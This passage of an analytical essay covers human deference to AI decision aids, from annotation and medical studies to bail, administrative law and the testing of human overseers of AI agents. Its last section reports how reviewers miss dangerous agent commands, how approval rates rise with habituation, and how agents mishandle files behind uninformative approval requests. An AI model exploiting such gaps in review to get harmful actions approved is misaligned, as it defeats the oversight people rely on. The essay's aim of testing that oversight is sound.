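Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara came close to running this test in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each quotation and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text, with or without AI named as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. A further group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1.

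Schroeder and colleagues measured how far annotators adopted the labels GPT-4 suggested. For each quotation, they calculated the share of suggested labels that at least three of the five annotators had also given, then averaged these shares across quotations. They repeated the calculation for at least four annotators and for all five.

| Annotators who also gave the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, unaided annotators | Share of GPT-4's labels, aided annotators |
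|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, and the 38% comes from the highlighted version. The quotations were the same in all three, so the evidence in them can't explain the range, although chance might explain some of it.

These percentages count only labels that GPT-4 suggested. If all five annotators gave a label that GPT-4 had missed, or all left a box empty, their agreement didn't count. If all five had ticked every box, they would have scored 100%. The rise from 8% to 38% is therefore a rise in unanimous support for the model's suggestions, and overall unanimity may have risen by a different amount.

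A second measure, the F1 score, guards against that. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model gives labels the annotators don't and when it misses labels they do give. Against the majority labels of unaided annotators, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Against labels that annotators had made with that same model's help, each averaged 0.79. A company that tested GPT-4 on labels its staff had made with GPT-4's suggestions would therefore get a flattering score, even though a person had reviewed every label.

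Schroeder and colleagues scored each model only against the annotators' labels made with that model's help, so their results don't settle whether the two groups of annotators reached different labels. Both scores were 0.79, which could happen either way. When they scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the result was 0.62. If both groups had reached the same labels, and each model matched those labels at 0.79 with unrelated mistakes, the models would match each other at roughly 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62. So the annotators may have converged on the evidence.

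If each group had instead followed its own model, GPT-4's F1 score against the labels made with Llama's help would be only about 0.62 × 0.79, or 0.5. F1 scores don't multiply exactly, but a score near 0.8 would suggest that the groups converged on the evidence, and one near 0.5 that they followed the tool. Schroeder and colleagues released their annotations, so someone could calculate the score.

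Unaided annotators labeled 4 of the 200 quotations as showing someone basing health decisions on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied that label to 19. A health official might plan a very different campaign depending on which figure they saw. The unaided annotators may have overlooked relevant quotations, or GPT-4 may apply the label too loosely. The annotators were crowd workers with no special knowledge of the community, and people who know it well might resist the suggestions more.

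### Time and attention checks missed the shift

Annotators who had GPT-4's suggestions in this experiment showed no sign of the very quick decisions that managers worried about deference often look for as evidence of low effort. They averaged between 66 and 79 seconds on each New York quotation, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were.

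Schroeder and colleagues also mixed in questions to check that annotators understood the task. People failed 11.6% of these overall, and the failure rate didn't change significantly when they had suggestions. Annotators who had help with the New York quotations also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. A supervisor with only these figures would have thought the staff careful and engaged, and missed that their labels had moved a long way towards the model's.

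The choice of check questions helps explain this. The researchers picked quotations and labels that nearly everyone had agreed on in a trial run, so that a wrong answer would show that somebody wasn't paying attention. A person can read closely enough to get these right and still accept the model's suggestion whenever a quotation is hard to classify. The checks would have to include difficult cases to detect that.

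Speed can also mislead in the other direction, because a reviewer who decides easy cases in seconds may simply be good at the job. Nearly a fifth of the unaided readings in the knee study took less than three seconds. When Baltay and colleagues excluded them, the tool's apparent benefit grew, because the quick readings were disproportionately of easy images.

### Asking for an answer before the tool's appears

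In the session with the tool, the students in the knee study recorded a diagnosis, saw the tool's, and could then revise their own. They changed 243 of 2,550 diagnoses. Unlike the accuracy figures, this count doesn't depend on which set of labels is right.

The students changed about 12% of their answers on images the panel found doubtful and about 7% on the others. Sensible people would treat advice this way, relying on it more when they can't tell for themselves. But some of the changes may be occasion noise, which is probably greater on difficult images.

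Recorded first answers can also show where an increase in agreement comes from. Suppose two caseworkers in a benefits office disagreed on 30% of files before the office had a tool, and a year after it arrived their final decisions differ on only 10%. If the answers they record before seeing the tool's now differ on 12% of files, most of the new agreement comes from how they read the files. If those first answers still differ on 30%, the new agreement comes from changes they make after seeing the tool's answer.

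When caseworkers' first answers grow more alike, the caseworkers may only have learned to predict the tool, including its mistakes. An office that gives different tools to different teams could check for this. If each team's first answers drift towards those of its own tool, the staff are learning to predict that tool.

Some annotation projects already withhold the model's output until annotators have made a first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which infers facts about speakers from what they say in several languages, does this, and an expert then reviews cases selected for disagreement. In some of those cases, the model had identified a clue that people missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". So a project can show the model's output late and still benefit from it. But knowing which label came from the model may influence the expert's final decision.

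An evaluator can also randomly assign half the deciders to see the tool's answer first and the other half to record their own answer before seeing it. Everyone ends up with the same information, so a difference between the two groups' final answers must come from the order. Psychologists call the pull of whatever a person sees first "anchoring". But people may also cling to an answer once they have written it down, so the difference doesn't show which order leads to better decisions.

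### Taking the tool away

People who have learned a common standard from a tool should still agree after the tool is removed. If they were only following the tool, their old differences should return, as some did among federal judges when *Booker* made the sentencing guidelines advisory.

Neither result is conclusive. People who still agree may have picked up mistakes from the tool as well as good habits. People whose differences return haven't necessarily abdicated, because someone who carefully weighs a good forecast against other evidence will also become less consistent without it.

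The timing of the comparison also matters. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial could measure at any given point. The example in the table uses invented accuracy rates for four groups of staff on the same day: 80% for those who have never had the tool, 88% for first-time users, 84% for those who have had it all along, and 76% for those who had it until it was removed that day.

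| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Had the tool all along, against never had it | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Immediate | Using it for the first time, against never had it | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation | Had it all along, against using it for the first time | 84 − 88 = −4 |
| Skilling | Just lost it, against never had it | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 4 points, but not that the gain had halved as people got used to the tool, or that they now did worse without it than if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

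A negative habituation effect may arise because people have started to accept everything the tool recommends, or because they have grown tired of it and begun to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

To estimate all four effects, they propose randomly dividing deciders into those who always have the tool, those who never do, those who start at staggered dates and those who lose it at staggered dates. This takes many deciders, because each group must be big enough to compare. The effects concern outcomes, which may require a reference standard, but an evaluator without one could compare how often people within each group disagree. The skilling effect covers only the first decision after the tool is removed, so the evaluator has to keep measuring to see whether the effect fades.

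### Does routine use erode skill?

Much of the evidence on whether people lose skills when they use a tool comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed in a particular patient. But if two large groups of patients are similar, a doctor whose skill hasn't changed should find at least one adenoma in about the same share of each.

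*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The tool marked possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after.

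Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, but other things could have changed between the two periods. The later patients were more often men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that unmeasured differences probably remain and notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

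In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors' behaviour changed but argue that this need not be harmful. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", where a doctor practises one task less, because a tool does it reliably, and gives other tasks more attention. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the tool off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

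If the drop is real, trials that switch a tool on and off may exaggerate its benefits. Suppose doctors' unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4% because they have come to rely on the tool, and the tool brings it back up to 28.4%. The trial will show a gain of 6 percentage points, although patients are no better off than before the doctors started using it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou thinks it's hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each earlier trial had already used AI.

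A later study in Norway removed the tool completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
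|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the tool. Afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues had allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so a drop almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with the tool than without it, which suggests that they may never have relied on it much, in which case they had little skill to lose by using it.

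Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection didn't decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

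In medicine, then, there is little evidence of lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence and found only the Polish study. An experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested a simpler task, giving 168 people reading-comprehension problems. About half of the people had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed for the last three problems. On those three, people who had lost the assistant solved 76%, and people who had never had it solved 89%.

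Part of that gap was a loss of persistence. The people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the problems, which can account for at most 8 of the 13 points. The rest may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability, because the control group had been solving problems unaided all along. The difference matters to employers because experienced staff who are out of practice may recover quickly, while new staff who have always had the tool may never have learned to do the job without it.

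These experiments measured skill, not whether agreement lasts after a tool is removed. The Norwegian figures give limited evidence on that question. The six experienced doctors' detection rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they had the tool, from 13% to 35% with it, and from 9% to 38% after its removal. The doctors saw different patients, so these ranges don't measure noise alone, but the tool seems to have done little to bring their rates closer together in the first place.

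## Is deferring to a more accurate tool always abdication?

A decider may have good reason to follow a tool on nearly every file if the tool is right more often than she is. In the imaginary benefits office, the tool and a caseworker disagree in 260 of every 1,000 cases, and the tool is right in 180 of those. If the caseworker knows only that she and the tool disagree, she should follow the tool.

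Sometimes she knows more than that. Suppose that on 20 of the 260 files she has spoken to the applicant and learned something the tool lacks, and that she is right about all 20. If she follows her own judgment on those and defers to the tool on the other 240, she will be right 92% of the time, which beats both the tool and her own unaided record. Her decisions will match the tool's on 98% of files. Deferring on the 20 as well would have been abdication. As it is, she defers a great deal but hasn't abdicated, because evidence can still change her decision.

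Deferring to a more accurate tool can be sound judgement if accuracy is all that matters. People who accept this still disagree about how far officials should defer, because they also want other things from an official decision.

### The case for following the better predictor

Sunstein argues for algorithms in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), relying mainly on Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions. They built an algorithm that used the information judges have at a bail hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record. If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

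The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to return to court and police rearrested 62.7%. Sunstein blames these errors on "current offense bias", judges' tendency to treat a high-risk defendant as safe if the present charge is minor and a low-risk one as dangerous if the charge is serious. He also cites work by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced in their mugshots, and it's hard to defend a right to that sort of individual consideration.

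For Sunstein, this is a moral question as well as a technical one. He told the website Thought Economics that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong". A judge who overrides a better predictor out of professional pride harms other people, whether the next victim of a crime or a harmless defendant who sits in jail. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Sunstein and colleagues, adds that African-Americans and Hispanics make up nine in ten of New York's jail inmates and would gain most if the city jailed fewer people.

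Kleinberg and colleagues also dispute the common complaint that algorithms are opaque. A judge may not know why she jailed someone, and nobody can rerun her decision with the defendant's sex changed. If the law makes an algorithm's designers keep the records, an investigator can rerun it this way and check what outcome they built it to predict and which data they used. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, likewise say that officials should ask whether an algorithm would work better than the people who do the job now, not whether it is perfect.

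The bail figures describe an algorithm that makes every decision, so they don't predict what happens when judges only receive its advice. They are consistent with the later finding that most bail judges' overrides did harm. But a few of those judges seemed to do better than the tool, and Sunstein accepts that people sometimes have local knowledge that an algorithm lacks and that algorithms are usually not spectacularly better than people. So even on Sunstein's view, the caseworker should probably keep to her own judgment on the 20 files.

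### What an official owes the person

Under English law, a caseworker who defers to the tool on all 260 files could be acting unlawfully, even on the 180 where the tool is right. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official has to use it. Lawyers call a refusal to do so "fettering" the discretion, and a court can overturn the resulting decision. In a lecture to government lawyers, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales discussed how this rule might apply to software. Courts that review official decisions mostly examine how the official reached them, not whether they were right, so a correct decision can still be unlawful.

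In a 1970 case, *Lavender*, a housing minister refused to let a company dig for gravel on farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister, though free to take advice, had in effect let a colleague decide. Kazim and Tomlinson, in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), think the same reasoning could cover an official who unreflectively follows a software prompt. When they wrote, no court had yet applied these principles to automation bias.

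Copying also makes it hard to give reasons. Public bodies in England have no general duty to explain their decisions, but courts usually require reasons for decisions that resemble a judge's. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's minimum term must show "how his mind is working". An official who copied a tool's answer has little reasoning to show. Someone could work out later why the tool gave that answer, but courts distrust reasons that officials produce only after a challenge. Sales thinks courts may need to be more flexible about automated systems, which often can't supply reasons when the decision is made.

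These rules partly reflect respect for people. Sales argues that a hearing has value apart from the information it produces, because a fellow human being has listened. He adds that a prediction based on past behaviour fails to account for a person's capacity to change.

The law professor Thomas Smith considers the hardest case for this view, where the machine's advice is reliably better than the official's judgement. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he accepts that deferring is then often rational. But he argues that there is still a claim to a decision by someone who must answer for it, and that this claim is the litigant's, not the judge's. Smith concludes that a judge who relies on the machine's analysis must adopt it, not merely sign it. Presumably this means that the judge has followed the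 reasoning, could defend it to the losing side, and would have rejected it if it had been unsound.

Smith also worries that deferring over a career may erode a judge's ability to notice when the machine is wrong, even though each act of deference may be sensible. The worry is greater if only judges who depart from the machine's recommendation have to justify themselves. Kentucky's bail law had a rule like that. The colonoscopy studies give this worry only weak support so far, although they tested a different skill.

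One reply is that a hearing is little comfort to a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses. Many claimants might choose a tool that is right 90% of the time over a caseworker who is right 80% of the time. If the claim to a decision that someone can answer for belongs to them, perhaps they can waive it, and an office could offer a quick automated decision with a human one on request. This would be harder to arrange at a bail hearing, where the public also has a stake in the result.

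The rule against fettering also allows an authority to follow a general policy, as long as it remains willing to listen. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and a company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal on this basis. Sales notes that judges increasingly value consistent policies and sometimes hold that applicants have a right to be treated according to a published policy. But officials may not, in the words of an earlier judgment, "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

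The caseworker who defers to the tool on 240 files and keeps her own decision on 20 is probably acting lawfully, provided she has read them all. Sales suggests that relying on a tool could be lawful if the official has considered all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

### Independence as the price of consistency

In *Learning to live with unequal justice*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky (2007) responds to *Refugee Roulette*, the study of differences between asylum judges. He agrees that these differences are unjust but argues that sometimes we must "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". He supports modest remedies, such as better training, lawyers for applicants, and reasoned opinions that bind later judges. Approval quotas, or punishments for judges who stray, might make decisions far more consistent,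 but he rejects both, mainly because they would erode judges' independence.

*Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2008) reports Legomsky's fear that politicians would fire the outliers. Many immigration judges have since lost or left their jobs. Whatever the cause, by mid-2026 the courts were refusing nearly every claim, which made them very consistent.

The opposing argument is that immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and that agencies decide cases partly to carry out government policy. Governments have some claim to even application of their policies. Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, says that the tension between supervising officials who decide cases and leaving them independent has troubled administrative law from the beginning. But Taylor notes that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, who had documented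 the disparities, recommended giving immigration judges more independence.

Judges may ignore a decision aid, unlike a quota, but if most of them defer to it, whoever controls its settings can influence them all at once. Suppose asylum judges rely on a tool that recommends approval for any claim scoring at least 60 out of 100. A government that wanted fewer approvals could raise the cutoff to 70 and get much of the effect of a quota without firing anyone. Legomsky's concern for independence is therefore a reason to ask who can change the tool.

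Disagreement may also help the law to develop. Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), argue that some cases force judges to engage with contested values. For example, social or technological change may have produced facts that lawmakers did not anticipate, or the legal standard may be too imprecise to settle the case. An appeal court can compare two reasoned answers when judges resolve such a case differently, but if both judges follow a tool trained on older cases, it sees only one answer and may never learn that the question was open. This is a good reason to protect independent judgement on new kinds of case, but a weak reason to tolerate different answers in routine cases.

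### Predictions and choices of value

Separating predictions from decisions about how to act on them resolves much of the disagreement. The bail algorithm ranks defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. As Sunstein says in the Blog of the APA lecture, its predictions are compatible with many political choices about crime and detention. A judge could accept the ranking and choose her own cutoff, which would preserve her discretion but also the level noise between her and her colleagues. If the legislature set the cutoff, that noise would largely disappear, and elected politicians would have to defend the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that using algorithms forces people to state such trade-offs in numbers.

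Some tasks mix prediction with moral judgment. Sales gives the examples of deciding whether someone is "of good character" or a danger to the community. A Virginia judge who always followed the risk score might have predicted reoffending better, but would also have let youth count against defendants, perhaps without noticing that this was a moral choice.

Software can also influence a decision before the judge sees a recommendation. According to Legal Theory Blog's abstract of Smith's essay, systems that prepare the record may determine which questions reach the judge. A judge could then answer every question carefully but never hear the one that mattered most to the litigant. Smith argues that no one can detect this by reviewing outcomes.

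### One shared error or many scattered ones

"Algorithmic monoculture" means many deciders or organisations relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Correlated errors weaken panels and appeals, and they also change who suffers from mistakes. For example, if 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, correlated errors affect which of them are wrongly rejected.

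| How the employers screen applicants | Wrongful rejections | People wrongly rejected at least once | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, each wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | About 651 | Almost certainly none |
| With one shared tool, wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| With one shared tool, wrong 5% of the time | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The better tool halves the number of mistakes but shuts 50 qualified people out of every job. Most applicants can cope with one or two unfair rejections, but being rejected by all ten employers could end a career, so it would be reasonable to prefer the less accurate system. However, the first row understates how many people are rejected everywhere, because it assumes that the employers' mistakes are independent. If the ten employers share a prejudice, some people will be rejected everywhere even without the software.

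A shared error may be easier to correct, which is the strongest point in its favour. If a tool undervalues people who took time off to raise children, its designers can fix the problem for all ten employers at once. Changing the same habit in ten recruiters would take longer, and some might never admit to it.

However, somebody has to discover the error first, and variation between deciders helps. Researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved only because other judges had released similar people. If every judge had jailed everyone the tool recommended jailing, nobody could have checked whether those people were dangerous. A court could recover some of this information by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, but it would have to justify the randomness to the people it jailed and to any victims of those it released.

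### Declared and undeclared deference

Two benefits offices might both accept the tool's answer on every routine renewal. One has published this policy, along with a definition of a routine renewal, the evidence that the tool outperforms caseworkers on such files, the name of the manager responsible, and a date for reviewing the policy. The policy lets any claimant with new evidence see a caseworker. The other office tells claimants that a caseworker reviews every decision, but its caseworkers click "approve" without opening the file.

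The two offices might make identical decisions. But claimants at the open office know what to challenge, and its managers know that no caseworker is checking routine files, so they can arrange another safeguard. Claimants and managers at the other office are relying on a caseworker check that isn't happening.

Undeclared deference can also be selective. Kazim and Tomlinson describe Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's numerical prediction than a human expert's. But in one experiment, they were more likely to rely on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name rather than a Dutch one. Case files would record each of these decisions as human judgement. A published rule for when to defer would at least have to treat both teachers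 alike.

Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that data on how often officials depart from a tool could reveal hidden deference, though governments often don't collect or publish those data. A low departure rate doesn't prove deference, since the caseworker who kept their own judgment on 20 files departed from the tool only 2% of the time.

An office may have good reason to stop reviewing some files, because if the tool is accurate enough, reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Openly automating such decisions may also become legally easier in Britain. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will relax restrictions on fully automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, though organisations must still explain the logic.

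In the strict sense, caseworkers who apply the published rule have abdicated on routine files, because they accept the tool's answer whatever the file contains. But they don't pretend otherwise, and a manager who must answer for the policy has weighed the evidence about that whole class of cases. The policy remains a considered one only while contrary evidence can still change a decision. If a claimant brings proof that the tool is wrong and the rule still requires the caseworker to refuse, then the office itself has abdicated, even if it did so openly.

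## How can an organisation test the people who oversee its AI systems?

An organisation that promises a human check on its AI system should know whether the people doing the checking would notice a mistake. Some of these people approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. Others review decisions that an AI has drafted, or grade one model's answers with help from another. All of them are deciders, and the proposed action, draft or suggested grade is their decision aid, so the tests for abdication apply to them too.

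### How closely people check AI agents

Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software, can stop before a risky step to ask its user's permission. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether they read the requests, because most are probably harmless and careful users would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

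Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they might be more careful with an employer's database.

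Anthropic published these results when it replaced most permission requests with an automatic checker, so it had a commercial reason to make the comparison. The checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the checker alone. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the checker blocks harmless ones.

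People who carefully check one part of an agent's work can be careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting files. The sample wasn't representative of all developers, but the result suggests that an organisation should test how people approve actions separately from how they review code.

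Records of everyday work are harder to interpret than a seeded-error test. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source software. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents were making fewer mistakes, and the study didn't measure the code's quality.

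Even repeated approval of the same kind of request may not show growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run by itself more often but also interrupt it more often. A test for these users should check whether they stop an agent that has started to do something harmful.

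### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which National Law Review lists as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that writes ordinary business software isn't on that list, but a tool that ranks job applicants probably is.

Under the current text of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

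Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes. But test results would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, because people who know about a danger don't necessarily review the AI's work carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents.

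The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person missed half of the false matches and their errors were independent, a quarter would get past both. If the same lookalikes fooled both people, close to half could get past. A test should therefore measure how often both people miss the same error.

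These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the rules but kept an existing 2030 deadline for public authorities. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as those listed above.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules began to apply, unless a significant change in design brings them under the rules sooner.

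Other systems already in use when the rules begin to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It also describes a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their text and their own opinions towards its suggestions. Reviewers who edit AI-drafted decisions may likewise come to believe the drafts, so asking them afterwards whether they really agreed won't reveal much.

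Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills" as one way for organisations to monitor over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes these drills as a form of seeded-error test and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to see whether staff fall for them.

### What differs from a court

A judge may decide a few dozen cases in a day, and a lawyer can point out when a risk score is wrong. A developer may face hundreds of requests from an AI agent, with nobody there to argue against approving them. Most are harmless, so the developer gets little practice at spotting dangerous ones.

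Reviewers may also see only what the AI system shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them among those 80, the agent's request for approval gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

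A developer who approves that request with no way to see the code hasn't abdicated. The approval would be much more worrying if the screen had listed the files the command would delete.

Experts may not agree on what counts as an error. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI. Before any discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they now felt strongly about. The study measured agreement between researchers from different discussion pairs, so the rise can't have come from people deferring to their partners. Some of it may have come from leaving out the less confident judgements.

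Ninety-two of the comparisons were between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement between experts on these was 77%, and the best AI model matched the researchers' choices on 60%. A reviewer who matched 77% might therefore be as good as another expert, and her disagreements with the answer key wouldn't all be mistakes.

Some of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. Errors like these are good to seed because experts will accept the correction once someone points it out. For example, an organisation could add to an AI summary the false claim that a proposal includes a control group. For matters of taste, it can vary the AI's suggestion at random and see how far people's answers follow it. This test doesn't require a right answer.

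### How many errors does a test need?

If 2% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, 1,000 reviewed outputs will contain about 20 errors. If reviewers catch 10 of them, the estimated catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 73%. Even if they caught all 20, the true rate could be as low as 83%. Someone would also have to check all 1,000 outputs to find out which 20 were wrong.

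If the organisation seeds 200 errors and reviewers catch 100, the interval narrows to about 43% to 57%. Collecting 200 natural errors would take about 10,000 reviews, or 200,000 if the system were wrong only once in a thousand outputs.

Putting 200 seeded errors into 1,000 reviews would raise the error rate from 2% to about 20%. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how people follow a tool less after learning that it has made mistakes. Reviewers who see so many errors may therefore trust the tool less than usual, and the test could overstate their normal catch rate. At one seeded error per 100 reviews, the same 200 errors would require 20,000 reviews, or 20 working days for 20 people handling 50 cases a day each. Anthropic avoided the problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command. With 1,053 testers, the interval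 around the 13.6% catch rate is still only about 12% to 16%.

Such a test measures the team much better than it measures any individual. If each of 20 reviewers sees 10 seeded errors and one reviewer catches five, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so it would be unfair to discipline her on that evidence.

These intervals also assume that the errors are independent. If all 200 are variations on four mistakes, reviewers will tend to catch or miss each type as a group, and the real uncertainty will be larger.

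### A testing procedure

The steps are the same for each kind of overseer, but the details differ.

| Reviewer's job | Judging without the tool | Example of a seeded error |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an agent's actions | Sees the command and its effects, but not the agent's explanation | The screen shows a command that would delete a customer database, but nothing runs |
| Reviews AI-drafted decisions | Writes a decision from the file | The draft ignores a medical report in the file |
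| Grades a model's answers with AI help | Grades the answer before seeing the AI's comments | The AI's comments praise an answer that contains a wrong dose |

1. **Measure a baseline before launch.** Several reviewers independently judge the same cases without the tool, and they judge some of the cases again weeks later. Engineers run the tool silently on those cases and store its output. The organisation then knows how much people disagree, how much each person varies, and how often they would have agreed with the tool anyway.

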